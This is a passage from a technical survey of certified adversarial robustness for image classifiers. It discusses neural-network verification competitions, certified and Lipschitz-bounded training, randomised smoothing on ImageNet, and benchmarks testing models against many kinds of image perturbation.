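| Vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000 to 76,000 | Every colour value by 1/255 | 200 | 61.5% |
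| Indoor scenes | 466,000 to 7.4 million | Tiny camera movements, such as 0.01 mm | 100 | 99% |
| Traffic signs, binary networks | 905,000 to 1.8 million | Every colour value by 1 to 15 levels | 45 | 80% |
| VGG16, ImageNet | 138 million | From one pixel to all 150,528 values | 18 | 100% |

These percentages are not certified accuracies, because the designers often chose difficult cases. For the vision transformers, for example, they removed pictures that a strong attack could break or that simple bounds could certify. The traffic-sign percentage includes no proofs of safety, because all 36 solved cases were counterexamples.

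### Why the VGG16 result is less than it seems

The difficulty of verifying a network depends less on its number of weights than on how many of its ReLUs could switch on or off. If an attacker may change only one pixel slightly, most ReLUs stay on or off throughout, and even a huge network behaves almost like a weighted sum. A result on VGG16, a standard ImageNet classifier with 138 million weights, therefore doesn't establish that verifiers can now certify ordinary ImageNet models. Some of the 18 VGG16 cases allow changes to just one pixel. Others allow changes to all 150,528 colour values, but Ladner and colleagues give no ε for them, so the result doesn't show how large a change the network withstands.

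Eighteen chosen cases also don't give a certified accuracy, which would require a representative set of test pictures. The time limits average 20 minutes per case. At that rate, checking the 50,000 pictures usually used to test ImageNet models could take one machine almost two years. Even a faster verifier couldn't prove ordinary classifiers robust on most pictures, because nearly every picture has an adversarial example at the usual values of ε.

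### Training networks that are easy to verify

Developers train the network with verification in mind so that they can obtain proofs for a useful share of pictures. Certified training lowers an upper limit on the loss over all permitted pictures. It calculates this limit from bounds on the margin. Adversarial training isn't enough, because it lowers the loss only on the altered pictures that an attack finds.

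Interval bounds are cheap enough to compute at every training step. Suppose the inputs to a layer have midpoints c and may vary by r on either side. If the layer multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights W and adds constants d, then

new midpoint = Wc + d

new variation = |W|r

where |W| is W without its minus signs. For x₁ − x₂ in the small example, this gives a midpoint of 0 and a variation of 0.2, the same range as before. The calculation costs little more than running the network twice.

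The bounds are loose, yet Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, note that the best current methods rely on them. Training can compensate for the looseness by changing the network until intervals describe it fairly well, but this restricts the network and usually reduces its clean accuracy a lot.

A method called MTL-IBP, which Alessandro De Palma and colleagues introduced in 2024, reduces this cost by mixing the two kinds of training:

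loss = α · (loss from interval bounds) + (1 − α) · (loss under a PGD attack)

The true worst-case loss lies between these two terms, because the attack may miss the worst picture and the intervals overestimate the loss. With α = 0 the method is ordinary adversarial training, and with α = 1 it uses only the intervals. (This α is unrelated to the one in α,β-CROWN.) A small α keeps the network more accurate but makes its robustness harder to prove, so developers use a complete verifier for the final test.

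One of the competition's benchmarks uses six networks trained this way. Before the competition, the benchmark's designer ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test pictures per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per picture. The last column counts the timeouts as certified, which gives the highest robust accuracy the network could have if the verifier decided all the other pictures correctly. Tiny ImageNet is a collection of small photographs in 200 classes.

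| Dataset and ε (L∞) | Network | Clean | Certified | Timeouts | Certified plus timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wider | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wider | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 35.92% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 30.17% |
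| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | Wider | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 32.36% |

At 2/255, the wider network has a lower certified accuracy than the standard one, but it could be more robust. Its true robust accuracy lies between 60.28% and 74.61%, a range that includes every possible value for the standard network. The timeouts on the wider network alone took almost 400 hours of computing.

At 8/255, the verifier leaves very few pictures undecided. The standard network's robust accuracy is at most 36.83%, so a better verifier could hardly raise the certified accuracy. The best adversarially trained network has 75.28% accuracy under attack at the same ε, which is higher than the standard network's accuracy on unaltered pictures. The certified accuracy is therefore low because making the network verifiable reduced its accuracy.

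Kaulen and colleagues found that progress at 8/255 has stalled. They tuned four training methods with the same automatic search and compared how each traded off clean and certified accuracy. Plain interval training, from 2018, was still among the best choices for higher clean accuracy. At 2/255, the newer methods had a clear advantage.

They also criticise the field's habit of tuning settings on the test pictures, though they did the same in their main comparison to match earlier work. When they repeated the CIFAR-10 tuning on separate pictures, the trade-offs were worse for every method. Published certified accuracies are therefore probably somewhat too high as predictions for new pictures, even if every proof is correct.

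Cutting the time limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds reduced the total verification time for MTL-IBP at 2/255 from 1,311 to 208 hours without changing which settings came out best. Kaulen and colleagues suggest that developers aim for networks that are quick to verify instead of spending more time on the last few pictures.

### Networks with a bounded Lipschitz constant

Another approach avoids the search altogether. The Lipschitz constant L of a network is the largest factor by which it can stretch a distance. If two pictures are a distance r apart, their scores differ by at most L · r. A developer who knows L can calculate a safe distance from the scores of the unaltered picture alone. For distances in L2, Brau and colleagues give it as

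safe distance = margin / (√2 · L)

The √2 is there because the margin is the difference between two scores, and a change to the input can move them towards each other. With L = 1, a margin of 0.5 guarantees that the label stays the same for every input change with an L2 length of up to 0.35.

The two-input network shows how to calculate L. Its first layer turns the inputs into x₁ − x₂ and x₁ + x₂, which stretches every distance by √2. ReLU never stretches distances. The last step combines a and b with weights of −2 and 1, which can stretch distances by up to √5. Multiplying these factors gives L = √10, or about 3.16. The margin at the original input is 0.5. Because the network outputs the margin directly, the √2 in the general formula isn't needed, and the safe distance is 0.5/3.16 = 0.158. The corners of the permitted square are 0.141 away, so this also proves the whole square safe, without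 considering which ReLUs are on.

In a deep network, the product of the factors is usually too large to give a useful guarantee. If each of 20 layers could double distances, the product would be about a million, and the safe distance would be practically zero. Developers therefore build every layer so that it can't stretch distances, often with orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect their inputs without changing lengths. The network then has an L of at most 1. Developers also train the network to produce large margins, because otherwise its guarantees would be correct but too small to matter in practice.

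Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, scaled this design up to two billion weights. Their training method moves each matrix only in directions that keep it orthogonal. They also replaced convolutions, the layers that combine neighbouring pixels, with shifts that move some values one position to the side. They proved that a single-channel convolution with wrap-around edges preserves all distances only if it is such a shift, possibly with its sign flipped.

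| Dataset | Weights | ε (L2) | Clean | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 512 million | 36/255 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 512 million | 108/255 | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| ImageNet | 2 billion | 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | 2 billion | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

The two ImageNet rows come from separately trained networks, and the CIFAR-10 network was trained with additional artificial images. The best earlier design in the paper's comparison, from 2025, used the same kind of additional data and certified 78.3% of CIFAR-10 images at 36/255 and 54.5% at 108/255. The new network improves on it by only 1.3 percentage points at the larger distance and is more than seven times the size.

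These limits are in L2 and are much smaller than they look next to the L∞ limits above. An L2 limit of 36/255, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 picture, changes each colour value by only 0.65 brightness levels. An L2 limit of 108/255 includes every L∞ change of up to 1.95/255, so LipNeXt's certified accuracy of 55.8% also holds for L∞ changes of almost 2/255. As a rough comparison, the standard MTL-IBP network reached 66.04% at 2/255. MTL-IBP is better against changes spread over the whole picture, but LipNeXt has a higher clean accuracy and its guarantee also covers larger changes to a few pixels.

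The main advantage of Lipschitz networks is speed, because a single run gives both the label and the guarantee. Their main limitation is that they restrict the choice of architecture. Brau and colleagues explain that attention, the core operation in transformers, has no finite Lipschitz constant in its standard form, and they know of no transformer certified at distances comparable to those of convolutional networks. Statistical certificates, covered in the next section, don't restrict the architecture.

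### Wrong proofs

All these guarantees depend on the verifier being correct, and verifiers are complicated programs. One source of error is rounding, because proofs usually treat the network's arithmetic as exact, while computers store numbers with limited precision. In the common 32-bit format, adding 1 to 100 million and then subtracting 100 million gives 0 instead of 1. The order of operations can therefore affect a network's scores, and a proof that the margin is at least 0.0000001 may not hold for the network as it runs on a computer.

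Kai Jia and Martin Rinard showed in 2020 that an attacker can exploit floating-point rounding errors in verification. They adjusted pictures until a complete verifier only just declared them safe, then found permitted changes that made the real network mislabel them. They also constructed networks for which an incomplete verifier returned false proofs. Such errors matter most for pictures with margins close to zero, so they probably have little effect on overall certified accuracy.

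Some verifiers account for rounding. PyRAT, which came third in 2026, does so when it runs on an ordinary processor. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) goes further, with 912 tasks in which verifiers must analyze the code and rounded numbers that a network actually uses. The largest networks in these tasks have 170,000 weights, far fewer than most of the image classifiers above.

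Rounding also makes it hard to judge a competition. In earlier years, the organisers accepted counterexamples that slightly exceeded the limit on the input change. One program could prove a property while another refuted a version with a slightly larger limit, and both answers could count as correct. In 2026, the altered input had to respect the limit exactly. If the network's output missed the required result by no more than 0.0001, the counterexample still earned points, but the organisers didn't use it to penalise a program that had reported a proof.

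Ordinary software faults can do more damage. *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024) describes one, in a footnote, in Marabou, the verifier that came third that year. For vision transformers, Marabou passed the problem to a commercial optimiser, which could report that no solution existed even where counterexamples were expected. The α,β-CROWN team discovered the fault.

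False proofs are hard to catch because a competition can penalise one only if someone has a counterexample. SoundnessBench addresses this with networks whose designers hid counterexamples that standard attacks such as PGD are unlikely to find, so any program that reports a proof in such a case must be wrong. In 2026, α,β-CROWN found 45 counterexamples in this benchmark, Vibecheck found 39 and PyRAT found 7. α,β-CROWN also gave its only incorrect answer of the main track on this benchmark, which its own team had proposed.

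The organisers marked 1,135 answers in the main track as incorrect, but this total includes missing and invalid counterexamples, so it overstates the number of false proofs. Agate accounts for 955, and its developer attributes its invalid counterexamples to a last-minute bug in the code that wrote them out. NeuralSAT had 94 and nnenum 58, mostly on a benchmark of sentence classifiers.

The competition could also have missed some false proofs. SobolBox reports a property as proved when sampling and optimisation find no violation, which its developer acknowledges is unsound. The competition still counted 204 of these unproved answers as proofs, though they may all be correct.

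The vision transformer results are more worrying. ACT, which finished tenth overall, reported proofs for all 200 pictures and received the top score on that benchmark, while α,β-CROWN proved only 123. Nobody produced a counterexample to ACT's answers, but the benchmark's designers had removed pictures with known adversarial examples, and they warn that it may therefore not reveal unsound verifiers. The organisers also marked ten of ACT's answers on other benchmarks as incorrect, so its perfect score deserves little confidence without independent confirmation.

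A verifier could provide that confirmation by writing out its proof in a form that a much simpler program can check. Researchers have begun to build verifiers that do this, and Ladner and colleagues name making such proofs compulsory in the competition as a longer-term goal.

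## Randomised smoothing on ImageNet

The verifiers in the last section have to follow a change through every layer of a network, which gets harder as networks grow. Randomised smoothing needs only the labels a classifier gives noisy copies of a picture, so it works with a network of any size or design. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, used it to certify classifiers of full-size ImageNet photographs. The guarantee is statistical and applies to changes of limited L2 length.

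### A vote over noisy copies

The method starts from any classifier f, called the base classifier. The smoothed classifier g adds random noise to the picture many times over and returns the label that f gives most often:

g(x) = the class c for which the probability that f(x + noise) = c is highest

The noise shifts each colour value by an independent random amount drawn from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with mean zero and standard deviation σ. If f labels 90% of the noisy copies of a photograph "hummingbird", g returns "hummingbird", whatever f returns for the photograph itself.

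The noise is heavy, with a typical shift of about 128 brightness levels when σ = 0.5 on the scale from 0 to 1. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, so the noise has a total L2 length of about 194, while the changes that the method certifies have a length of around 1. A change that small hardly alters the distribution of noisy copies, so the vote can't change much either.

An ordinary network classifies noisy copies of pictures poorly because its training data included none. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained their base classifier, a standard network called ResNet-50, on noisy pictures.

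### The certified radius

Let pA be the share of noisy copies that f assigns to the winning class, and pB the share of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that g returns the same label for every picture within an L2 distance of

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Φ⁻¹(p) is the point that has a fraction p of the area under a standard bell curve to its left. It is 0 for p = 0.5, 1.28 for p = 0.9 and −1.28 for p = 0.1.

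Testers usually estimate only pA and assume that all the other votes went to a single runner-up, so pB = 1 − pA and the formula simplifies to R = σΦ⁻¹(pA). With σ = 0.5 and pA at least 0.9, R is 0.64. With a change of that length, an attacker can shift every colour value in the photograph by 0.42 brightness levels, 100 values by 16 levels each, or a single value by 163 levels.

The simplification usually reduces the certified radius only slightly, because most of the losing votes tend to go to one class. It works poorly when those votes are scattered across many classes. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) points out that the full formula can certify an image even when pA is below one half. For example, with σ = 0.5, a winning class with 45% of the votes and a runner-up with 10% give a radius of 0.29, while the simplified formula gives no certificate.

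### Why the guarantee holds

Suppose an attacker adds a change δ to the hummingbird picture. All the tester knows about f is that it assigns the label "hummingbird" to at least 90% of the noisy copies of the original. The proof shows the lowest that share could be for noisy copies of the altered picture.

1. The noisy copies of the original and of the altered picture form two overlapping clouds of the same shape, a distance |δ| apart.
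2. The worst possible f would give its "hummingbird" labels to the noisy pictures that are most typical of the original cloud compared with the altered one. The Neyman-Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about the best way to tell two distributions apart, shows that no other choice leaves the altered picture with a smaller share.
3. For Gaussian noise, those pictures are all the ones on one side of a flat boundary at right angles to δ. The worst f is therefore a linear classifier.
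4. The boundary lies σΦ⁻¹(pA) from the original picture, or 0.64 in the example. As the attacker moves towards it, the "hummingbird" share falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − |δ|/σ), where Φ(z) is the fraction of the bell curve to the left of z. A change of length 0.3 leaves at least 75% of the vote, and one of length 0.64 leaves at least 50%.

The real f is probably nothing like this linear classifier, but it can't do worse. Cohen and colleagues also proved that, for any change longer than R, some base classifier with the same vote shares at the original picture has a smoothed version whose label changes. Improving the formula therefore requires more information about f than its vote shares.

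The certificate can still be far too cautious for a particular network. Suppose f returns "hummingbird" everywhere except in a narrow strip centred on the picture, and the strip contains 49% of the noisy copies. Moving the picture away from the strip's centre lowers that share, so g returns "hummingbird" everywhere and no attack can succeed. But the vote at the centre is 51% to 49%, so the certified radius is only 0.025σ.

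Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018) gave the first guarantee of this kind in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*. Differential privacy adds noise to calculations on a database so that changing one record barely affects the results. Lecuyer and colleagues treated a picture as the database and its pixels as the records, and certified a network for ImageNet. Their bound was much looser, though, giving a radius of 0.195 instead of 0.64 for σ = 0.5 and vote shares of 90% and 10%.

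### Estimating the vote

Nobody can calculate the vote shares of a large network exactly, so Cohen and colleagues estimate them by sampling:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies and note the most common label.
2. Classify 100,000 new copies and count how many get that label.
3. Calculate a lower limit on pA that holds with 99.9% confidence.
4. If the limit is above one half, put it into the formula and return the label with its radius. Otherwise abstain.

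The number of samples limits the radius that can be certified. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the tester can conclude only that pA is at least 0.99993, which gives a radius of about 3.8σ. A classifier with σ = 0.25 therefore can't be certified at a radius of 1.0 with 100,000 copies. Ten times as many copies would raise the maximum radius to only about 4.35σ.

The procedure is also slow. Certifying one ImageNet image took 110 seconds on a graphics card of the time. At that rate, certifying all 50,000 images in the standard test set would take more than 1,500 hours of processor time (*RRISE*, 2026). Cohen and colleagues certified 500 of them, so their results have a margin of error of about four percentage points.

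Hu and colleagues, whose Lipschitz networks give a guarantee in a single run, criticise smoothing both for the amount of computation it needs and for its false certificates. They add that the computation has confined most tests to 1,000 pictures or fewer. The objection about computation seems much stronger, because a picture that isn't robust has at most a 0.1% chance of getting a false certificate. Cohen and colleagues give a correction for such errors, which lowers a certified accuracy of 49% on 500 pictures to about 48%. Reducing the chance of error to one in a million, with the same 100,000 copies, lowers the ceiling only from 3.8σ to 3.6σ.

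### The guarantee covers the vote, not the network

The certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier g. The base classifier f, run once on an image without noise, may be as easy to fool as any undefended network. If a company certified g but deployed f alone to save time, an attacker might fool f with a change much smaller than the certified radius.

The deployed system therefore has to add noise and take a vote on every picture. Prediction needs fewer noisy copies than certification, because the system only has to identify the winning class. With 100 copies, a prediction took 0.15 seconds. The system abstains if the lead is too small to be statistically significant. This happened on 12% of ImageNet pictures with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. Most of the abstentions with 100 copies were on pictures that g would have got wrong anyway.

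An attacker can exploit the abstentions. In the hummingbird example, a change of length 0.6 is inside the certified radius of 0.64, but it could reduce the winning share to 53%. With 100 copies and only two classes in contention, the system needs a split of about 67 to 33 to answer, so it would nearly always abstain. Within the certified radius, the guarantee rules out a wrong label (apart from the small chance of error) but not an abstention. That may be acceptable in a photo service, but a car's vision system needs a fallback for when it declines to classify a sign.

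### From 49% to 71% on ImageNet

Cohen and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 49% at an L2 radius of 0.5 and 37% at 1.0. The method of Lecuyer and colleagues reached at most 16% at 0.5.

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues made the large improvement in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022), without training a network for the purpose. They built on denoised smoothing, a 2020 method by Hadi Salman and colleagues in which the base classifier is a denoiser, which removes the noise from each copy, followed by an ordinary classifier, which labels the result. The 2020 version used specially trained denoisers and certified 33% at a radius of 0.5.

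Carlini and colleagues replaced the denoiser with a diffusion model, an image generator trained to turn noise into pictures step by step. Such a model is already trained to remove many levels of noise, so the team only had to find the step whose noise level matched σ and run the model once from there. They combined a public diffusion model with a public classifier that was 88.6% accurate on ordinary ImageNet pictures, and tested the combination on 1,000 pictures with 10,000 noisy copies of each.

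The table gives the certified accuracy at four L2 radii. Each row is a separate smoothed classifier.

| Base classifier | σ | Clean | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 trained on noise (2019) | 0.25 | 67% | 49% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| ResNet-50 trained on noise (2019) | 0.5 | 57% | 46% | 37% | 0% | 0% |
| ResNet-50 trained on noise (2019) | 1.0 | 44% | 38% | 33% | 19% | 12% |
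| Diffusion denoiser and classifier (2022) | 0.25 | 82.8% | 71.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Diffusion denoiser and classifier (2022) | 0.5 | 77.1% | 67.8% | 54.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Diffusion denoiser and classifier (2022) | 1.0 | 60.0% | 50.0% | 42.0% | 29.5% | 13.1% |

The zeros come from the sampling ceiling, which is about 3.2σ with 10,000 copies.

Running the diffusion model for one step worked better than running all its steps. The full process produces sharper images, but it adds details that can belong to a different class. Training the model on many noise levels also helped. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5, a classifier correctly labelled 72.3% of images denoised by a standard diffusion model, compared with 60.1% of those denoised by a model trained only at that noise level.

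Part of the gain came from better classifiers and more training data. When Carlini and colleagues used a CIFAR-10 classifier trained only on that dataset, certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 fell from 63.0% to 55.7%, still well above Cohen and colleagues' 43%. The advantage disappeared at large radii. At a radius of 3.0 on ImageNet, the best specially trained method in the comparison reached 23.4% certified accuracy, against 13.1% for the diffusion denoiser. Carlini and colleagues suspect that when the noise is very strong, the denoiser adds too much detail that was not in the original image.

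These components closely resemble those of the diffusion-based purification that failed in the re-tests Talluri reviews. But the certified figures come from counting votes, so a better attack can't lower them.

Smoothing also certifies far more ImageNet images than deterministic proofs do. At a radius of 1.0, the Lipschitz network of Hu and colleagues certified less than half as many images as the diffusion method. The comparison isn't quite even, because the smoothed classifier used extra training images and needs thousands of runs per certificate.

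### Choosing the noise level

The table shows the main trade-off, which is that a larger σ makes larger radii possible but destroys more of the picture. For the diffusion method, raising σ from 0.25 to 1.0 lowered clean accuracy by almost 23 points and certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 by 21 points. The headline figures of 71.1% and 54.3% come from two different classifiers, and a company can't get both from one deployed model with a fixed σ.

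Too much noise can also make a class disappear from g's predictions. Suppose all the images that f labels "hummingbird" lie within a distance of 10 from one photograph. With σ = 0.5, noisy copies of an image lie about 194 from the original, so f labels almost none of them "hummingbird" and g never returns that label. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) studies this effect for simple shapes. For a class that fills a cone, the certified radius grows with σ, then shrinks to zero, and a narrower cone disappears at a lower σ.

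An obvious remedy is to choose σ separately for each picture, but this can break the proof. The proof compares two clouds of the same width, and an attacker's change might lead the system to choose a different σ for the altered picture. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, showed that the guarantee survives if σ stays the same everywhere within the certified radius. To ensure this, they smooth the choice of σ as well:

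1. A first smoothed classifier predicts the best σ for the picture from a short list, and gets its own certified radius.
2. A second smoothed classifier uses that σ to label the picture, and gets another.
3. The final radius is the smaller of the two. The chances of error add up, so each stage gets half of the permitted total.

On CIFAR-10 this worked well at both small and large radii, but it took about 60% more computation per prediction. On ImageNet, Sun and colleagues report relative gains of 8.6% at a radius of 0.5 and 17.1% at 1.0 over earlier methods. A relative gain of 17.1% would raise certified accuracy from 40% to 46.8%.

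Other recent work aims to reduce the computation required. *RRISE* trains a second network to predict the vote shares directly, then uses a set of test pictures to correct the predicted radii so that they hold with a stated probability. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) also proposes substitutes for the full sampling procedure. Its guarantees are marginal, meaning that they hold on average over pictures. This is enough to estimate a classifier's certified accuracy, but it gives less assurance about any one picture than the original certificate.

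### Why L∞ limits are out of reach

An attacker with an L∞ limit of ε can change all d colour values by ε at once, which makes a change with an L2 length of ε√d. A certificate with an L2 radius of R therefore covers every L∞ change only up to R/√d. For an ImageNet photograph, √d is 388, so the certified L∞ limit is 388 times smaller than the L2 radius. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) applies the same conversion to network traffic, where the classifier has few protected inputs and the limit is four or five times smaller than the radius.

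Certifying the usual CIFAR-10 L∞ limit of 8/255 on an ImageNet photograph would take an L2 radius of 12.2. Even if all 100,000 noisy copies were classified the same way, σ would have to be at least 3.2, more than three times the range from black to white. No classifier could recognise much in such noise. The diffusion method certified 38.1% of pictures at an L2 radius of 1.5, which corresponds to an L∞ limit of just under 1/255.

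A better conversion wouldn't give a larger L∞ radius. Cohen and colleagues proved that vote shares under Gaussian noise can certify an L2 ball of radius R and nothing beyond it, and any L∞ box larger than the largest one that fits inside this ball has corners outside it. They hoped that other kinds of noise would suit other norms, but Aounon Kumar and colleagues proved in 2020 that, for a large class of distributions that add noise to each value independently, the L∞ radius shrinks with dimension at least as fast as it does for Gaussian noise.

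Higher resolution isn't a disadvantage in itself, however. If a photograph has twice as many pixels in each direction, a classifier can average every block of four pixels, which halves the noise. It can therefore tolerate twice the σ and certify twice the L2 radius. The square root of d also doubles, so the L∞ limit stays the same, but it was already very small.

### Average certified radius

Many papers on smoothing summarise a classifier in one number, the average certified radius, which is the mean of the radii over all test pictures, with misclassified pictures counted as zero. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, proved that a useless classifier can have an arbitrarily high average certified radius.

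A classifier that labels every CIFAR-10 picture "frog" is right on the 10% of pictures that show frogs. Its vote is always unanimous, so each of those pictures gets a certified radius of 3.8σ, and the average over all pictures is 0.38σ. Noise never affects its answer, so its developer can make this average as large as they want by increasing σ.

The score also increases far more when a classifier improves on easy pictures than on hard ones, because Φ⁻¹ rises steeply as pA approaches 1. Raising the vote on an easy picture from 99% to 99.9% adds 0.76σ to its radius. Raising the vote on a hard picture from 40% to 60% turns a failure into a certified success but adds only 0.25σ. Sun and colleagues found in their experiments that existing training methods had raised the average while consistently making classifiers less robust on hard pictures. They then deliberately exploited the score, partly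 by discarding hard pictures from training, and reached a record average on CIFAR-10.

They recommend publishing the distribution of pA over the test pictures instead. This lets a reader calculate the certified accuracy at any radius and see how many pictures the classifier fails on. The distribution also doesn't depend on the number of noisy copies the way an average radius does, since much of that average may come from easy pictures whose radius is limited by the number of copies.

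## Testing one model against many kinds of change

Almost every robustness figure so far holds for one norm and one value of ε. An attacker who ignores that norm can choose other changes, including some that people barely notice. Suppose a 32 by 32 picture shows a black square, 16 pixels wide, on a white background, and the attacker moves the square one pixel to the right. Sixteen pixels on the left turn white and sixteen on the right turn black, so 96 colour values, three per pixel, change by the full range. A person would still see the same picture. The change has an L∞ norm of 1, about 32 times the usual limit of 8/255. Its L2 norm is 9.8, while no change within the 8/255 limit has an L2 norm above 1.74. Rotating the picture by 4 degrees has a similar effect near its edges, where pixels move by about one place.

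Raising ε until it covers the shift doesn't help, because an L∞ limit of 1 allows every possible image. A norm limit cannot describe how real images vary, which *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) counts among the main limitations of norm-based training. Testing a model against such changes requires separate attacks.

### MultiRobustBench

In *MultiRobustBench*, Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023) tested 16 defended CIFAR-10 networks against nine types of attack at 20 strengths each, or 180 attacks per network and 2,880 evaluations in all. The attacker had full access to the network.

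- Three attacks keep to an L1, L2 or L∞ limit.
- Two attacks warp the picture. StAdv optimises a small shift for every pixel, and the elastic attack also blurs the pattern of shifts so that neighbouring pixels move together.
- ReColor replaces colours with similar ones and treats neighbouring pixels alike.
- Two attacks alter the numbers that JPEG compression uses to store a picture, within an L1 or L∞ limit.
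- The last attack limits LPIPS, a distance based on the internal values that two pictures produce in a trained network. It matches people's sense of similarity better than the norms do.

Dai and colleagues also tested rotations and whole-image changes in hue, brightness and contrast, but left them out of the ranking because these attacks were much weaker. A rotation attack can adjust only the angle, while StAdv can adjust every pixel's position.

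Some attacks are harder to resist than others, so plain accuracy would make a network look bad for failing where every network fails. The benchmark therefore compares each network with a specialist, a small network trained against the attack in question:

score = 100 × accuracy of the tested network / accuracy of the specialist

If the specialist keeps 50% accuracy under an attack and the tested network keeps 20%, the score is 40. One leaderboard ranks the networks by their average score over all attacks and attack strengths, and another by their lowest score.

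A network trained on L1, L2 and L∞ attacks together with extra data had the best average, 67.76. A network trained only on L2 attacks, with a million artificial images, came close with 65.44.

The best worst-case score was 3.30. Because a specialist's accuracy can't exceed 100%, the network with that score had at most 3.3% accuracy under at least one attack. Random guessing among ten classes gives 10%. A classifier that gave every image the same label would also be 10% accurate, so it would have ranked first on the worst-case leaderboard with a score of at least 10.

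The warping attacks did the most damage. None of the 16 networks had been trained against them, and the best scores, averaged over the 20 strengths, were 38.48 for elastic attacks and 50.35 for StAdv. Even the network most robust to elastic attacks therefore had well under half the accuracy that training against them would have given.

Methods that raise scores on a single norm were much less reliable here. Among the further networks that Dai and colleagues trained, smaller ones generally scored higher than larger ones, perhaps because large networks fit the training attack too closely. Training on extra images raised the average score but usually left the worst case about the same. In networks trained on LPIPS attacks, it clearly reduced robustness to StAdv and ReColor. Training these networks for longer also raised the average but lowered the worst case, because they became weaker against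 elastic attacks.

### Training against several norms

Much of the work since then has kept to the three norms and tried to make networks resist attacks in all of them at once. The usual measure is union accuracy, the share of pictures that the network classifies correctly under every attack. It can be far lower than the accuracy for any one norm. If three attacks each cause errors on a different 30% of the pictures, the network has 70% accuracy under each attack but a union accuracy of 10%.

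*Robust CurveMoE* (2026) describes a system of several networks that chooses how to use them for each picture. On CIFAR-100, it correctly classified 28.40% of pictures under the L1 attack. Its union accuracy, the share of pictures classified correctly under all three attacks, was 18.23%, compared with 15.86% for the better of two earlier methods. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, union accuracy rose from 37.52% to 39.65%. Both gains are about two percentage points, and at least one attack still succeeded on most pictures in each dataset.

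Union accuracies from different papers are hard to compare. *S2O* (2026) reports record union accuracy on CIFAR-10 under two sets of limits. One allows L∞ changes of 2/255 and L2 changes of 0.5, and the other allows 8/255 and 1.5, so a score under the first is little help in predicting the score under the second. *Generalist++* (2025) uses the word "union" for the average of the L∞ and L2 accuracies. If those accuracies are 50% and 70%, the average is 60%, but at most 50% of the pictures can have survived both attacks.

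Training against more attack types also takes more computation. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) explains that some methods pick an attack at random at each step, while others favour the type that the network currently resists least. The second approach requires tracking robustness to every type, which takes a lot of computation when there are many. Developers can also train only against attacks that are already known.

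### Snow, warps and other effects

*Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues, 2019, revised in 2023) describes ImageNet-UA, which tests networks on attacks they have not trained against. Its main score uses eight attacks that developers may not train on, including artificial snow, elastic warping, coloured polygons laid over the picture (Kaleidoscope), and horizontal bars with shifted colours.

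The attacker doesn't change the pixels directly. Each attack is a function A that applies an effect to the picture x, with a list of settings δ:

altered picture = A(x, δ), with the size of δ at most ε

For snow, the settings are the brightnesses of individual flakes. The attacker runs PGD on these settings, δ, to find the most harmful ones, so the norm limits the settings rather than the pixel changes. Optimised settings cause large drops in accuracy, compared with moderate drops from random settings. Kaufmann and colleagues also ran a human study to check that the images still showed the same things at the strength used for the main score.

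The table gives accuracy in percent for some of the networks they tested. The L∞ column is for changes of up to 4/255, and the last column is the average over all eight effects.

| Network and training | Clean | L∞ | Elastic | Snow | Kaleidoscope | Eight effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 76.1 | 0.0 | 4.4 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 1.6 |
| ResNet-50, L∞ attacks at 8/255 | 54.5 | 38.9 | 11.8 | 15.6 | 0.7 | 10.0 |
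| ResNet-50, L2 attacks at 5 | 56.1 | 34.1 | 11.9 | 15.4 | 0.3 | 13.9 |
| ViT-base, L∞ attacks at 4/255 | 76.8 | 57.1 | 26.3 | 27.1 | 8.1 | 25.8 |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large, ordinary | 87.3 | 0.0 | 39.1 | 4.0 | 16.1 | 19.2 |
| DINOv2 ViT-large, ordinary | 86.1 | 15.3 | 42.6 | 14.2 | 46.2 | 27.7 |

Adversarial training on a norm partly carries over to other effects. The two adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50 averaged 10.0% and 13.9% on the eight effects, up from 1.6% without that training, but scored 38.9% and 34.1% under the L∞ attack. ConvNeXt-V2-large, a newer and larger network without adversarial training, did better than both on the eight effects but failed on every picture under the L∞ attack, so it would rank below them on L∞ score alone.

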